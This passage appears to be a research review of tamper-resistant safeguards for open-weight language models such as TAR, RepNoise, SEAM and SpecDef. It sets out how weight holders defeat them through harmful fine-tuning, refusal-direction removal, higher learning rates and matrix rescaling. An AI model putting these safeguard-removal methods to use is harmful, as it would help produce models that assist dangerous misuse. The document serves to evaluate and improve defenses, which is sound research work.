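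Kuo and colleagues consider their attacks part of the open-weight threat model, and they are right that a weight holder can carry them out. But Tamirisa and colleagues claimed only that their safeguards resist fine-tuning, so by Carlini and colleagues' rule these attacks don't refute the claim. They do show that resistance to fine-tuning may give little protection in practice.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reaches a similar conclusion with three other open-weight models. One had a self-destructive safeguard of the same general type as SEAM, and another had learned safe behavior during its original training. Combining malicious system prompts with fixed openings substantially increased harmful responses, and so did removing refusal from the models' internal representations.

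Developers can defend against particular attacks. Kuo and colleagues trained a model against direction removal and cut that attack's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning worked as well as before. Adding the same training to TAR gave success rates of 67% for direction removal and 43% for fine-tuning. Young cites a defense that plants decoy directions and cut one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. But an attacker who knows about such a defense can switch methods, and Young's results suggest that the choice of method matters. In five pairs of older and newer models, the newer model kept from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more of its refusals than the older one after direction removal. After the rank-50 method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Compared with direction removal, the rank-50 method lost less effectiveness on the newer Gemma and OLMo models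 and more on the newer Qwen model, although each of these comparisons rests on a single run.

### The tampered model has to work

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier needs only one wrong answer and doesn't care what the classifier does with other images. A weight holder needs the altered model to still reason, write and recall facts. Most large changes to a network's weights would destroy those abilities, so most of the changes a weight holder could make are useless to them.

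When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting the damage to its general abilities, its score on their general test fell from 59% to 18%. The model agreed to harmful requests but probably couldn't have helped much with them. When they allowed a loss of at most 10%, this ruled out some attacks on each of the 21 models, but every model still had at least one attack that pushed harmfulness above 0.74.

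How much removing safeguards damages a model depends on the method. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing a refusal direction, which they could not test on the largest model, had almost no effect on quality. Neither method changed the models' scores on hazardous biological knowledge much.

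A weight holder can also get around part of the requirement. Kuo and colleagues mention that an attacker can keep both versions of the model, sending ordinary questions to the original and only harmful ones to the tampered copy. The copy then has to be competent only at the harmful task.

The need for a competent answer may still be an obstacle when the task is difficult. Young cites a study in which removing a direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. But jailbreakers have the same problem, and Young also cites work in which jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by as much as 92%. The need comes from what the attacker wants, so it is more a difference between language models and image classifiers than between tampering and prompting.

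Capability loss has so far been a bigger problem for TAR's developers than for its attackers. Before any attack, Kuo and colleagues' TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the model they started from scored 68.0%. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tracked safety and capability throughout 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning, defining safety as the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model got wrong. TAR averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. That safety score means the model answered about 8% of the questions correctly, far below chance, so it was probably failing to give usable answers at all.

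SEAM uses the capability requirement more deliberately. It is meant to leave anyone who fine-tunes the model for harm with a useless one. The requirement would protect the model well if a safeguard could do this for every kind of tampering, but SEAM links harmful and general ability only through fine-tuning. When Kuo and colleagues removed a refusal direction instead, the model's MMLU score went from 63.0% to 61.5%.

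## Does unlimited compute make the weight holder's task different in kind?

A weight holder can keep attacking for as long as they like, but so could the researchers who broke the image defenses. The perturbation budget ε caps what any attack on an image can achieve, however long it runs, whereas fine-tuning has no such cap. Fine-tuning stops making economic sense once training a new model would be cheaper, but that point can be about a million times the cost of a typical research attack.

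### The developer moves first

The developer of an open-weight model has to settle on a safeguard before release. The weight holder then studies it and chooses the data, the training method and the length of the attack. They work on their own hardware, where nobody limits their attempts or notices the failed ones. If nothing works, they can wait until someone publishes a better attack, then use it on the same files.

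Casper and colleagues note that a company hosting its own model can, among other things, check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, and patch or withdraw a model that proves hazardous. Limiting queries may also help, since prompt injections tend to succeed more often when the attacker can make more of them. Once weights are public, little can be done except to track where they go. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation because prevention alone is not reliable after release.

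But most of the record of broken defenses comes from attacks on models the attackers ran themselves, not on hosted products. The researchers who re-tested image defenses in 2018 and 2020 ran the classifiers on their own machines, with white-box access and no query limit, and nobody could patch a defense during the test. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will spend whatever time it takes. Letting the attacker move second makes an open-weight release riskier than a hosted model, but it is no reason to expect more failures than the old record shows, because those attackers also moved second.

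### Why longer attacks stop helping on images

Most attacks on images proceed in small steps, or iterations. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations and check that the curve levels off, so that doubling the iterations changes nothing. If the curve is still rising, the evaluator stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic cases in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

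In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) applied this check to a defense that trains a classifier to give similar outputs for an image and a perturbed copy of it. The defense's designers had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against attacks aimed at a particular wrong label. When Engstrom and colleagues ran the designers' test code with 100 iterations instead of 20, accuracy fell sharply. With up to 1,000 iterations of a standard attack, it fell to 0.6%. The designers replied that their figures came from different models, which they had not released. Attacks on the defended classifier took more iterations than attacks on an ordinary one, but at the perturbation budget tested, accuracy ended near zero for both.

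The curve levels off because ε limits how far each pixel can change. After each iteration, a standard attack moves any pixel that has overshot the limit back to it. If ε is 8 of the 255 brightness levels and each step is one level, a pixel can reach its limit in eight steps. After that, the attack can only search for a better combination of pixel changes inside the same small region. The highest loss in that region is fixed, so more compute cannot raise it.

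Mądry and colleagues found that the model's loss stopped rising after a small number of attack iterations. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This helps explain why adversarial training can work. A developer who trains against short attacks is already training against inputs nearly as bad as any that longer attacks of the same kind would find.

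Fine-tuning has no equivalent of the perturbation bound ε. The weight holder is limited by the attack budget C, and a larger C lets them reach more models. Each training step starts where the last one ended, and no rule keeps the weights close to the released version. The harm score has a maximum, so it must level off eventually, but it may reach the level of an undefended model first. It could also level off lower, for instance if the safeguard leaves the model in a region where training makes no progress. But a tester who sees a flat curve cannot rule out a later rise.

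The number of training steps is also a poor measure of effort, because a step can be large or small. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines resistance as the number of steps an attacker needs. In its tests, a model protected by TAR still scored only 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, the setting that controls step size. With a fivefold higher learning rate, it scored 61% after about 126 steps. Raising the learning rate takes the attacker no extra effort. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of safeguards that work by slowing training down, an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed by increasing the model's size linearly.

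### Four models of the attacker

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have designed their safeguards for an attacker who stops early. They surveyed fifteen safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025, and found two basic strategies. "Anchoring" is meant to keep the model from learning harmful behavior, while "self-destruction" is meant to make the model's general abilities collapse as it learns that behavior.

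They found that these strategies use four templates for the loss that the developer minimizes during training. Each contains an alignment loss L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well. L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and L_h is the loss on harmful examples, which falls as the model learns to give the harmful answers. D_h and D_c are sets of harmful and ordinary examples, and λ, α and β set how much each term counts.

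**Robust basin.** The developer looks for weights that stay aligned under any change δ in a limited set Δ:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

This closely resembles Mądry and colleagues' formula, with the perturbation applied to the model's weights or activations instead of the image. Six of the fifteen safeguards, including Vaccine and VAA, use it or a close analogue. It assumes that the attacker's changes will stay within Δ. The threat model for images holds the attacker to ε, but Δ limits only the developer's simulation of the attack.

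**Information removal.** The developer tries to leave the attacker nothing to build on:

L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h)

The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly on harmful examples. R_purge penalizes useful structure in the activations those examples produce. A safeguard called RepNoise does this by pushing the activations toward random noise. The assumption is that an attacker needs the internal features present at release and cannot rebuild them through training.

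**Look-ahead.** The developer simulates an attack and penalizes its result:

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

The simulated attack may be a single training step or a short run. TAR sets R so that the attacked model θ′ remains safe, while CTRAP, a self-destruction method, sets it so that θ′ is useless. Either way, the developer assumes that real attacks will resemble the simulated ones, including in length.

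**Coupling.** The developer ties harmful progress to general damage:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

SEAM does this by training the model so that its gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning it toward harmful answers should then also make it worse at ordinary tasks. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, and undoing this behavior is meant to damage its ability to follow instructions. These methods depend on the link between harmful training and lost competence surviving as training continues.

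None of these terms applies after release. Zloczower and colleagues infer that enough fine-tuning will take a model beyond the region or attack length its developer prepared for. This explains why protection is not guaranteed, but protection can still hold, because training against short attacks can also give resistance to longer ones. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) trained a very small language model to be hard to adapt for identifying people's gender from their biographies. They simulated attacks of only 16 steps, yet when they then fine-tuned the model for up to 1,000 steps, it did about as badly as a model that started from random weights. They tested one narrow task on a tiny model, so only experiments can settle whether such resistance extends to modern chat models.

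### What happened when training continued

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen safeguards to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned every protected model, and an unprotected copy, on 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, with three passes through the examples (epochs) per run, for a total of 72 runs on protected models. At 21 points during training, a judge model rated the usefulness of the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tracked capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

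All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528. Anyone who downloaded one of the protected models and trained it for three epochs would have gained almost as much as from the unprotected one.

The attacker usually kept a working model. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while the capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537. Other attacks reduced the model's capability. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then declined to 0.241, as capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, close to what guessing would score. The resulting model was more harmful than at release but of little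 use.

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception, since its harmfulness never passed 0.069 at any learning rate. But the model scored only 0.425 for capability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so the developer had given up much of its usefulness to protect it. TAR has had the same problem.

"All 72" is less decisive than it sounds, because any rise counted, and the smallest was 0.022. The final levels on Llama-3.1 are better evidence. The timing also fits the paper's explanation only loosely. If safeguards mainly delayed the attacker, harmfulness should have risen clearly later in protected models, but in most runs it rose during the first epoch, as it did in the unprotected model. Many of these safeguards seem to have been weak against a moderate attack, so their failure had little to do with how long the attacker trained.

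Zloczower and colleagues also used the same standard attack on every safeguard without tailoring it, whereas the attackers who broke image defenses often had to design a new attack for each. But not every result contradicts what a safeguard's designers claimed. Some of the fifteen safeguards came from research on fine-tuning services, where the provider also controls later training. The researchers adapted another, SAM-unlearning, from removing biological knowledge to refusing harmful requests.

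Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran each setting once, with one dataset and one training objective. They lengthened the attack only by repeating the same examples. Their six safeguards don't include TAR, SEAM or any from the information-removal template. They had used the capability questions to choose settings for four of the safeguards, so those questions are not an independent test. The attack was also limited to three epochs, and VAA on Zephyr might not withstand a longer one.

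### The cost of starting over

"Unbounded compute" is a misleading description of the weight holder, even though no one else sets the limit. An attacker who could afford to train a comparable model without safeguards would gain nothing by tampering with this one. Henderson and colleagues built this into their definition of success: a safeguard should make tampering so costly that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". They measured the compute that a released model saves its attacker:

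saving = C(random weights, p) − C(released weights, p)

Here C is the compute needed to reach performance p on the harmful task from each starting point. An ideal safeguard reduces the saving to zero for the harmful task and preserves it for legitimate tasks. Later researchers, including Tamirisa and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues, also excluded attackers who could train their own model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds that someone with far greater resources could also repurpose a different model.

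This ceiling is very high. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) give the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. Two of the six are for computing the model's prediction, and four are for computing how to adjust the weights. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

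According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. For the version with 8 billion parameters, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

In the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, three passes through 9,000 examples make 27,000 example passes. They cut each example off at 512 tokens, so the model processed at most 13.8 million tokens. The attack on an 8-billion-parameter model therefore took at most

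6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (13.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Pretraining took about 1.1 million times as much compute as the attack. The true ratio is higher, because many examples were shorter than 512 tokens and the attack used LoRA, which skips part of the work of adjusting weights. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million hours on H100 chips. At the same efficiency, the attack would take less than an hour and a half on a single chip. The attacker could double the attack's length twenty times and still use less compute than pretraining did.

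The most extensive resistance claims also fall far below the ceiling. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. It discusses whether withstanding 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is enough, and notes that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. For the Llama model, 300 million tokens is one fifty-thousandth of the pretraining data and takes about 29 chip-hours to train on.

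An attacker may have cheaper alternatives to pretraining, which would lower the ceiling on the cost of an attack. Henderson and colleagues point out that malicious users can switch to an equally capable open model if one exists. An attacker can also train a new model to imitate the protected one. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image generators, excludes this attack because no safeguard in the weights can withstand it in principle. Compute also may not be the main expense. *Deep Ignorance* cites a figure of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests. If an attacker needs specialized data on that scale, collecting it could cost far more than a day or two of chip time, so a safeguard that made this necessary would have some value even if it added little compute.

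By the same arithmetic, developers with large budgets could prepare for much longer attacks than researchers usually simulate. One of Tamirisa and colleagues' training runs had 750 steps. Simulating one full three-epoch attack at every step of such a run would use less than a thousandth of the compute that went into pretraining Llama 3.1 8B. By comparison, the simulated attacks in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* lasted only about three to five updates. Developers would still have to choose how long an attack to simulate before release, and an attacker could train for longer than that.

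### Claims with and without a budget

The effect of unlimited compute on the expected failure rate depends on what a research group claims. If the group claims that its safeguard withstands 500 steps of a specified kind of fine-tuning, an attacker's ability to run 500,000 steps doesn't affect whether the claim is true, so it gives no reason to adjust the failure rate taken from adversarial-example defenses. If the group claims that its safeguard is durable and names no budget, that rate is probably too low. Attackers of image models soon gained little from extra iterations, while someone fine-tuning a model may keep making progress well beyond the number of steps the group tested.

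The rule about iterations carries over to weights with one change. On images, a flat curve is good evidence that more of the same attack will not help. For weights, it supports a claim of resistance only up to the compute budget tested. The useful result is therefore the amount of resources an attacker needs to get a model that is both harmful and capable, compared with the amount needed for the easiest alternative. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and capability throughout the attack and running the same attack on an unprotected model for comparison.

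Testers cannot follow the curve all the way to the amount of compute used in pretraining, but they can go much further than three epochs. Doubling the compute of the attack on Llama 3.1 ten times would bring it to about 1,400 chip-hours, or roughly a week on a machine with eight H100s. That is still only about a thousandth of the compute needed to train the model from scratch.

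## Do gradients fail the defender in the same way in both settings?

In fine-tuning, the gradient sets the direction of each step, so more training helps someone who holds the weights only if those steps make progress. Some tamper-resistant safeguards passed their designers' tests largely because the simulated attacker's training went wrong, and they failed once someone trained the model differently. Gradient masking protected many image defenses in much the same way, though the parallel is close only for some safeguards and is poor for others.

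### Both attackers have gradients

Most attackers in the record of broken image defenses had white-box access, so they could compute gradients just as a weight holder can, unlike someone who reaches a model only through a company's interface. Athalye and colleagues withheld from the attacker only the outcome of any random choices the defense made while running. Gradient access is therefore no reason to expect tamper-resistant safeguards to fail more often than image defenses did.

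The two settings differ mainly in what the attacker adjusts. Both attackers start from a loss L(θ, x, y). An image attacker computes ∂L/∂x, the effect of each pixel on the loss, and changes the image. An attacker who holds the weights computes ∂L/∂θ, the effect of each weight on the loss, and changes the model. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, can compute both gradients in one backward pass through the layers.

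The two settings differ when a defense obstructs the gradient. The attackers who broke thermometer encoding replaced its step function with a smooth approximation, but only while computing gradients, and the finished image still had to fool the real classifier. Someone who holds a model's weights can permanently change whatever part obstructs the gradient, because the changed model is what they want.

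However, a weight holder's mistakes do more damage than an image attacker's. An image attacker who takes too large a step gets a bad image but leaves the classifier undamaged, while a weight holder who does so may wreck the model they hoped to use. They can start again from the original file, but a safeguard that makes such accidents likely is an obstacle that image attackers never faced.

### How TAR and RepNoise work

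TAR is the most closely studied attempt to build such an obstacle. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues train the model as follows:

1. They apply an initial safeguard called Random Mapping, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward fixed random vectors, one for each token.
2. They simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, choosing the type of attack at random from a set.
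3. At intervals along the attack, they compute a tamper-resistance loss, which is high if the attacked model is recovering the hazardous knowledge.
4. They return to the weights from before the attack and compute a retain loss, which is high if the model has become worse at ordinary text or if its activations have drifted from those of the starting model.
5. They adjust the pre-attack weights to reduce both losses, then go back to step 2. They do this 750 times.

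The whole procedure seeks weights that solve

min over θ of λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where the expected value E averages over the simulated attacks, and the two λs set how much each loss counts. To calculate step 5 exactly, the developer would have to trace how every starting weight affects the outcome of 64 updates, which is too expensive for a large model. TAR uses an approximation. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as if the attack had only added a fixed amount to each one.

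The choice of L_TR was crucial. Henderson and colleagues had rewarded the model whenever the attacker's own loss was high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss spike in the first few steps, but the loss stayed low after that. They switched to entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability, to try to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value" for the whole attack.

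In the TAR paper's tests, TAR models averaged 35.2% on WMDP-Bio after 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 64.9% for an earlier unlearning method and 70.5% for the model with no safeguard. With Random Mapping but no simulated attacks, the average was 61.6%, so most of the resistance came from steps 2 to 5. The resistance lasted well beyond the 64 simulated fine-tuning steps, and longer simulations made it last longer. The benefit was much smaller for refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against ordinary refusal training.

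The first version of the paper claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The current version claims hundreds of steps, and its standard attack has 500. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that a fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds, which determine the order of the training examples. They had therefore tested the model only on orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks. After they corrected the fault, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000 steps.

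RepNoise, the information-removal safeguard that Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, is simpler and does not simulate an attack. It pushes the model's activations on harmful questions and answers toward random noise at every layer. The team reported that a protected Llama-2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that high learning rates could break the safeguard.

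### New seeds, then steadier training

Qi and colleagues tested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the models the designers had released. For RepNoise they kept the designers' code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original test had always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as one without RepNoise.

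They then repeated three of the attacks on TAR, again with five seeds each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought WMDP-Bio accuracy back to about 45%. With new seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy. An attacker needs only one successful run, so this refuted the original claim. It doesn't refute the revised one, because these attacks lasted 1,000 steps.

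To find out why some runs failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the size of the gradient during training. The gradient was enormous in the first few steps on the TAR model, and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to break the model. When they used routine measures to stabilize the start of training, the jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy.

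This gives a less flattering explanation of the flat, high loss that Tamirisa and colleagues aimed for. Their objective rewards any starting weights from which the simulated attack ends in near-random guessing, and that can happen because the attack's first steps wreck the model. They also mention that where TAR kept accuracy on hazardous topics low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was low too. They consider that the attacker's problem, which is fair under the capability requirement, but we would also expect low general accuracy if the attacker's training run had crashed.

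The knowledge was still in the model. Qi and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy lost under TAR by fine-tuning on the same data that TAR had used to preserve ordinary abilities. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behavior.

Other problems did not involve gradients. An early TAR model scored 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format but over 45% when testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to contaminated training data and released a corrected model, which no longer had the weakness but often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

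### How close is this to gradient masking?

Athalye and colleagues distinguished defenses that a designer builds to disrupt gradients, such as thermometer encoding, from models that learn to disrupt them during training. TAR resembles the second kind, because its training procedure rewarded whatever made the simulated attack fail, though nobody designed it to produce unstable gradients. The fault with the seeds fits this explanation, since TAR did best against the orderings used in its training.

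The two settings are most alike in how defenses passed their designers' tests. In both, designers ran an attack that their own defense had disrupted, and they took the attack's failure as evidence that the weakness was gone. An attacker who fixed the optimization could still exploit the weakness within the original threat model.

Some of the warning signs also carry over. Athalye and colleagues advise testers to be suspicious if an attack on an image fails with no limit on the perturbation, because such an attack should always succeed. Fine-tuning has no distance limit either. In one of Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 of 1,000 steps and stayed high throughout. They presented this as the method working as intended, but a tester of image defenses would have suspected a faulty attack.

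Another sign of gradient masking is that an attack without gradients succeeds where attacks with gradients fail. Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers from models protected by SEAM and TAR by removing a refusal direction, which requires no gradients. This is only weak evidence of masking, because the designers trained both safeguards to resist fine-tuning, not direct edits to the weights.

The analogy is looser for the gradient. Thermometer encoding makes the gradient zero or undefined, whereas TAR's gradient is correct but very large, and an attacker who takes more care can follow it. The nearest input-space category is what Athalye and colleagues call exploding gradients, which arise when a defense runs an image through a long chain of computations. TAR's instability is also selective. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts at a low learning rate, its economics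 score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose by only two points.

The most important difference is the defender's goal. An image defense is supposed to ensure that no damaging perturbation exists within ε. Making one hard to find doesn't help, because the maximum in the defender's formula stays the same. The weight-space formula instead limits the attacker's resources, so a safeguard that made harmful fine-tuning require more resources would lower the maximum over the attacks within that limit. Disrupting the attacker's optimization is therefore a legitimate aim here. TAR's problem is that an attacker needs so few resources to fix the disruption.

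Not all safeguards rely on disruption, either. Zloczower and colleagues point out that self-destruction methods such as SEAM leave the harmful gradient visible and try to make following it damage the model. Methods that remove information aim to leave nothing useful for the gradient to amplify. Evidence about masking is less relevant to both kinds of method. By contrast, *Gradient Immunity*, a paper from August 2026, proposes a layer that openly suppresses or blocks gradients from harmful examples. Its protection depends on a form of release in which users can train most of the weights but a small safety-critical component stays intact.

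### Curvature and the learning rate

TAR's unstable gradients were a by-product of its training. Rosati and colleagues set out to produce instability and to work out how much protection it could give.

Their starting point is curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Take a model with a single weight *w* and a loss of ½*Lw*², where *L* is the curvature. The gradient is *Lw*, so a training step with learning rate η changes the weight to

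w − ηLw = (1 − ηL)w

If η is 1/*L*, the weight reaches the minimum at zero in one step. If η is more than 2/*L*, each step overshoots by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.1 is ideal for a curvature of 10, but with a curvature of 10,000 it multiplies the error by −999 at every step.

A language model has billions of weights, and its loss has a different curvature in each direction. The sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all of them, so training is very slow in the flatter directions. The attacker can lower the learning rate to keep training stable, but many language models learn nothing at rates below about one millionth because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature is high enough, no learning rate is both stable and large enough for the model to learn.

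Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *b* and then by *a*, with both equal to 1. If the developer changes *b* to 1,000 and *a* to 0.001, the output stays the same for every input. But the same change in *a* now changes the output a thousand times as much, and for a squared-error loss the curvature in *a* is a million times higher.

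In a real network, *a* and *b* are matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor α, then inserts a new matrix beside each one to cancel the extra stretch. This function-preserving rescaling leaves every output the same apart from rounding errors, but training behaves very differently. Even with α at one billion, scores on general tests moved by no more than about a point.

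Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama model that had already been through unlearning. With α at 10,000, retraining it on hazardous biology diverged at all five learning rates tested, and WMDP-Bio accuracy ended below 20%. Blocking fine-tuning on harmful requests as reliably required a higher α, and they report success at one million. Three optimizers designed to cope with curvature also failed once α was large enough. But SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to publish a model's weights.

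### Earlier safeguards at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues ran the same retraining attack on earlier methods. The table gives the average number of steps before the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio or, if it never did, its score when the run ended after 510 steps.

| Method | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 120 | 33 | 20 |
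| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning | 56% after 510 | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 47% after 510 | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | 31% after 510 | 126 | 66 |

Testing only at the lowest rate would suggest that TAR and RepNoise work. At the four higher rates in the study, RepNoise barely delayed the attack. TAR made the attack take about four to seven times as many steps as with no safeguard, but still passed 60% within about 130 steps, well short of the 500 in its revised claim. A model trained on filtered data lasted longer than any of these but also passed 60% at the highest rate.

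Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR's resistance varies with the learning rate, so this is more a reason to distrust averages than a contradiction of their results. They averaged over 26 attacks, but an attacker would choose the most effective one. Qi and colleagues make the same complaint about LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. LoRA had already defeated TAR in the designers' own tests, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks in the original average.

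Rosati and colleagues examined the singular values of the protected models to find out whether the older safeguards work by raising curvature, as SpecDef does. The values were close to those of an ordinary model. The gradients were often larger than normal at first, which agrees with what Qi and colleagues saw in TAR. In some resistant runs, including those on RepNoise, the gradients later became very small and the loss stopped changing. Rosati and colleagues infer that these methods leave the model in a region where the loss is flat for the harmful task specifically.

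That flatness is easily undone. After a slight increase in curvature, the RepNoise model reached 63% in 26 steps, compared with 46% after 510 steps before the change. TAR weakened too, though some of the runs diverged. So a mild form of the rescaling that SpecDef uses works as an attack on older safeguards. Part of the effect may be the same as raising the learning rate, because the model with no safeguard also trained faster, in 20 steps instead of 100.

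They considered another explanation from Athalye and colleagues, that the safeguards make gradients noisy. If so, averaging over more examples should have helped the attacker, but it made little difference for most methods.

### What the limit theorem proves

Anyone who has the weights and recognizes SpecDef can undo it by multiplying each pair of matrices back together, and Rosati and colleagues admit that SpecDef is not secure. Their theorem covers versions in which the developer has hidden the rescaling.

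Suppose the largest singular value in any of the model's *n* matrices is *M*. The attacker can replace each matrix with a product of *k* matrices that has the same overall effect. The stretch is then shared among them, so none needs a singular value above *M*^(1/*k*). This takes at most (*k* − 1)*n* extra matrices, which means the model's size grows in proportion to *k*. To bring the largest value down to some manageable level *r*, the attacker needs

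k ≥ log M / log r

If *M* is a million and *r* is 100, then *k* is 3. Increasing *M* to a trillion only doubles *k*, to 6. The developer can increase the stretch with almost no effort, but the attacker's work grows only with the logarithm of the stretch.

In a test on a small model of 360 million parameters, with every layer rescaled, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger when α was 100,000 and about ten times larger when α was 10 million. These multiples are relative to the model's size after SpecDef, which had already more than doubled it. Memory use rose from 1.63 to as much as 9.30 gigabytes. The three-epoch attack on Llama 3.1 8B described earlier takes less than an hour and a half on one chip, so ten times as much computation would still take under 15 chip-hours, though the larger model might need several chips to hold it.

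Rosati and colleagues prove this result for simple feed-forward networks and extend it to transformers under further technical assumptions. Inputs must be bounded, and the parts of the network between the weight matrices must not amplify signals or their derivatives without limit. Under those assumptions, they also prove that a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, which is why they regard the attack as universal. The attacker must still know or guess that the developer has manipulated the curvature. The theorem bounds singular values, not training time, so the evidence that training recovers comes from the experiments.

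Rosati and colleagues conclude that any method that works by slowing harmful training is vulnerable to this attack. Their analysis of older safeguards supports a narrower conclusion. TAR and RepNoise do not inflate singular values, so splitting up their matrices would undo nothing, and Rosati and colleagues say elsewhere that their framework does not rule out such methods as a class. These methods failed in experiments, but the theorem does not show that they had to fail. A future safeguard might create task-specific flatness that is harder to disturb, or combine several obstacles whose effects add up. The theorem also doesn't apply to a safeguard that leaves the model without the knowledge an attacker wants, since that safeguard would not depend on slowing training.

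### A shared cause or a shared failure rate?

The failure rate of past defenses might help someone guess how many of the next ten safeguards will break, but not which ones. Knowing a shared cause of failure can help them guess which, if they can tell how each safeguard resists attack. In the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, attacks at least partly broke all seven defenses that masked gradients, while the two that didn't mask them performed as claimed. Masking therefore distinguished the defenses that broke from those that didn't, which the overall failure rate of seven in nine could not do. This was not a blind prediction, because the researchers classified the defenses in the same study in which they attacked them.

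For the comparison with tamper resistance, a shared cause of failure is better evidence than a shared failure rate would be. Two fields could have similar failure rates by coincidence, or because the attackers in both chose weak targets. The finding that TAR passed its designers' tests through unstable training, and failed when somebody stabilized the training, is harder to dismiss. The RepNoise results are also more credible because Domenic Rosati, the lead author of the 2026 paper, had led the development of RepNoise.

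The evidence is still thin. Qi and colleagues examined only one safeguard's mechanism in detail, and they describe their explanation as a suspicion. Carlini and Nasr, who had re-tested input-space defenses, co-wrote the paper, so the team knew what kind of failure to look for and may have found it sooner than others would have. Gradients aren't needed to explain the RepNoise result with new seeds, because the designers had tested only one ordering of the data. A safeguard that doesn't mask gradients may also fail for other reasons, as most of the language-model defenses tested in 2025 did.

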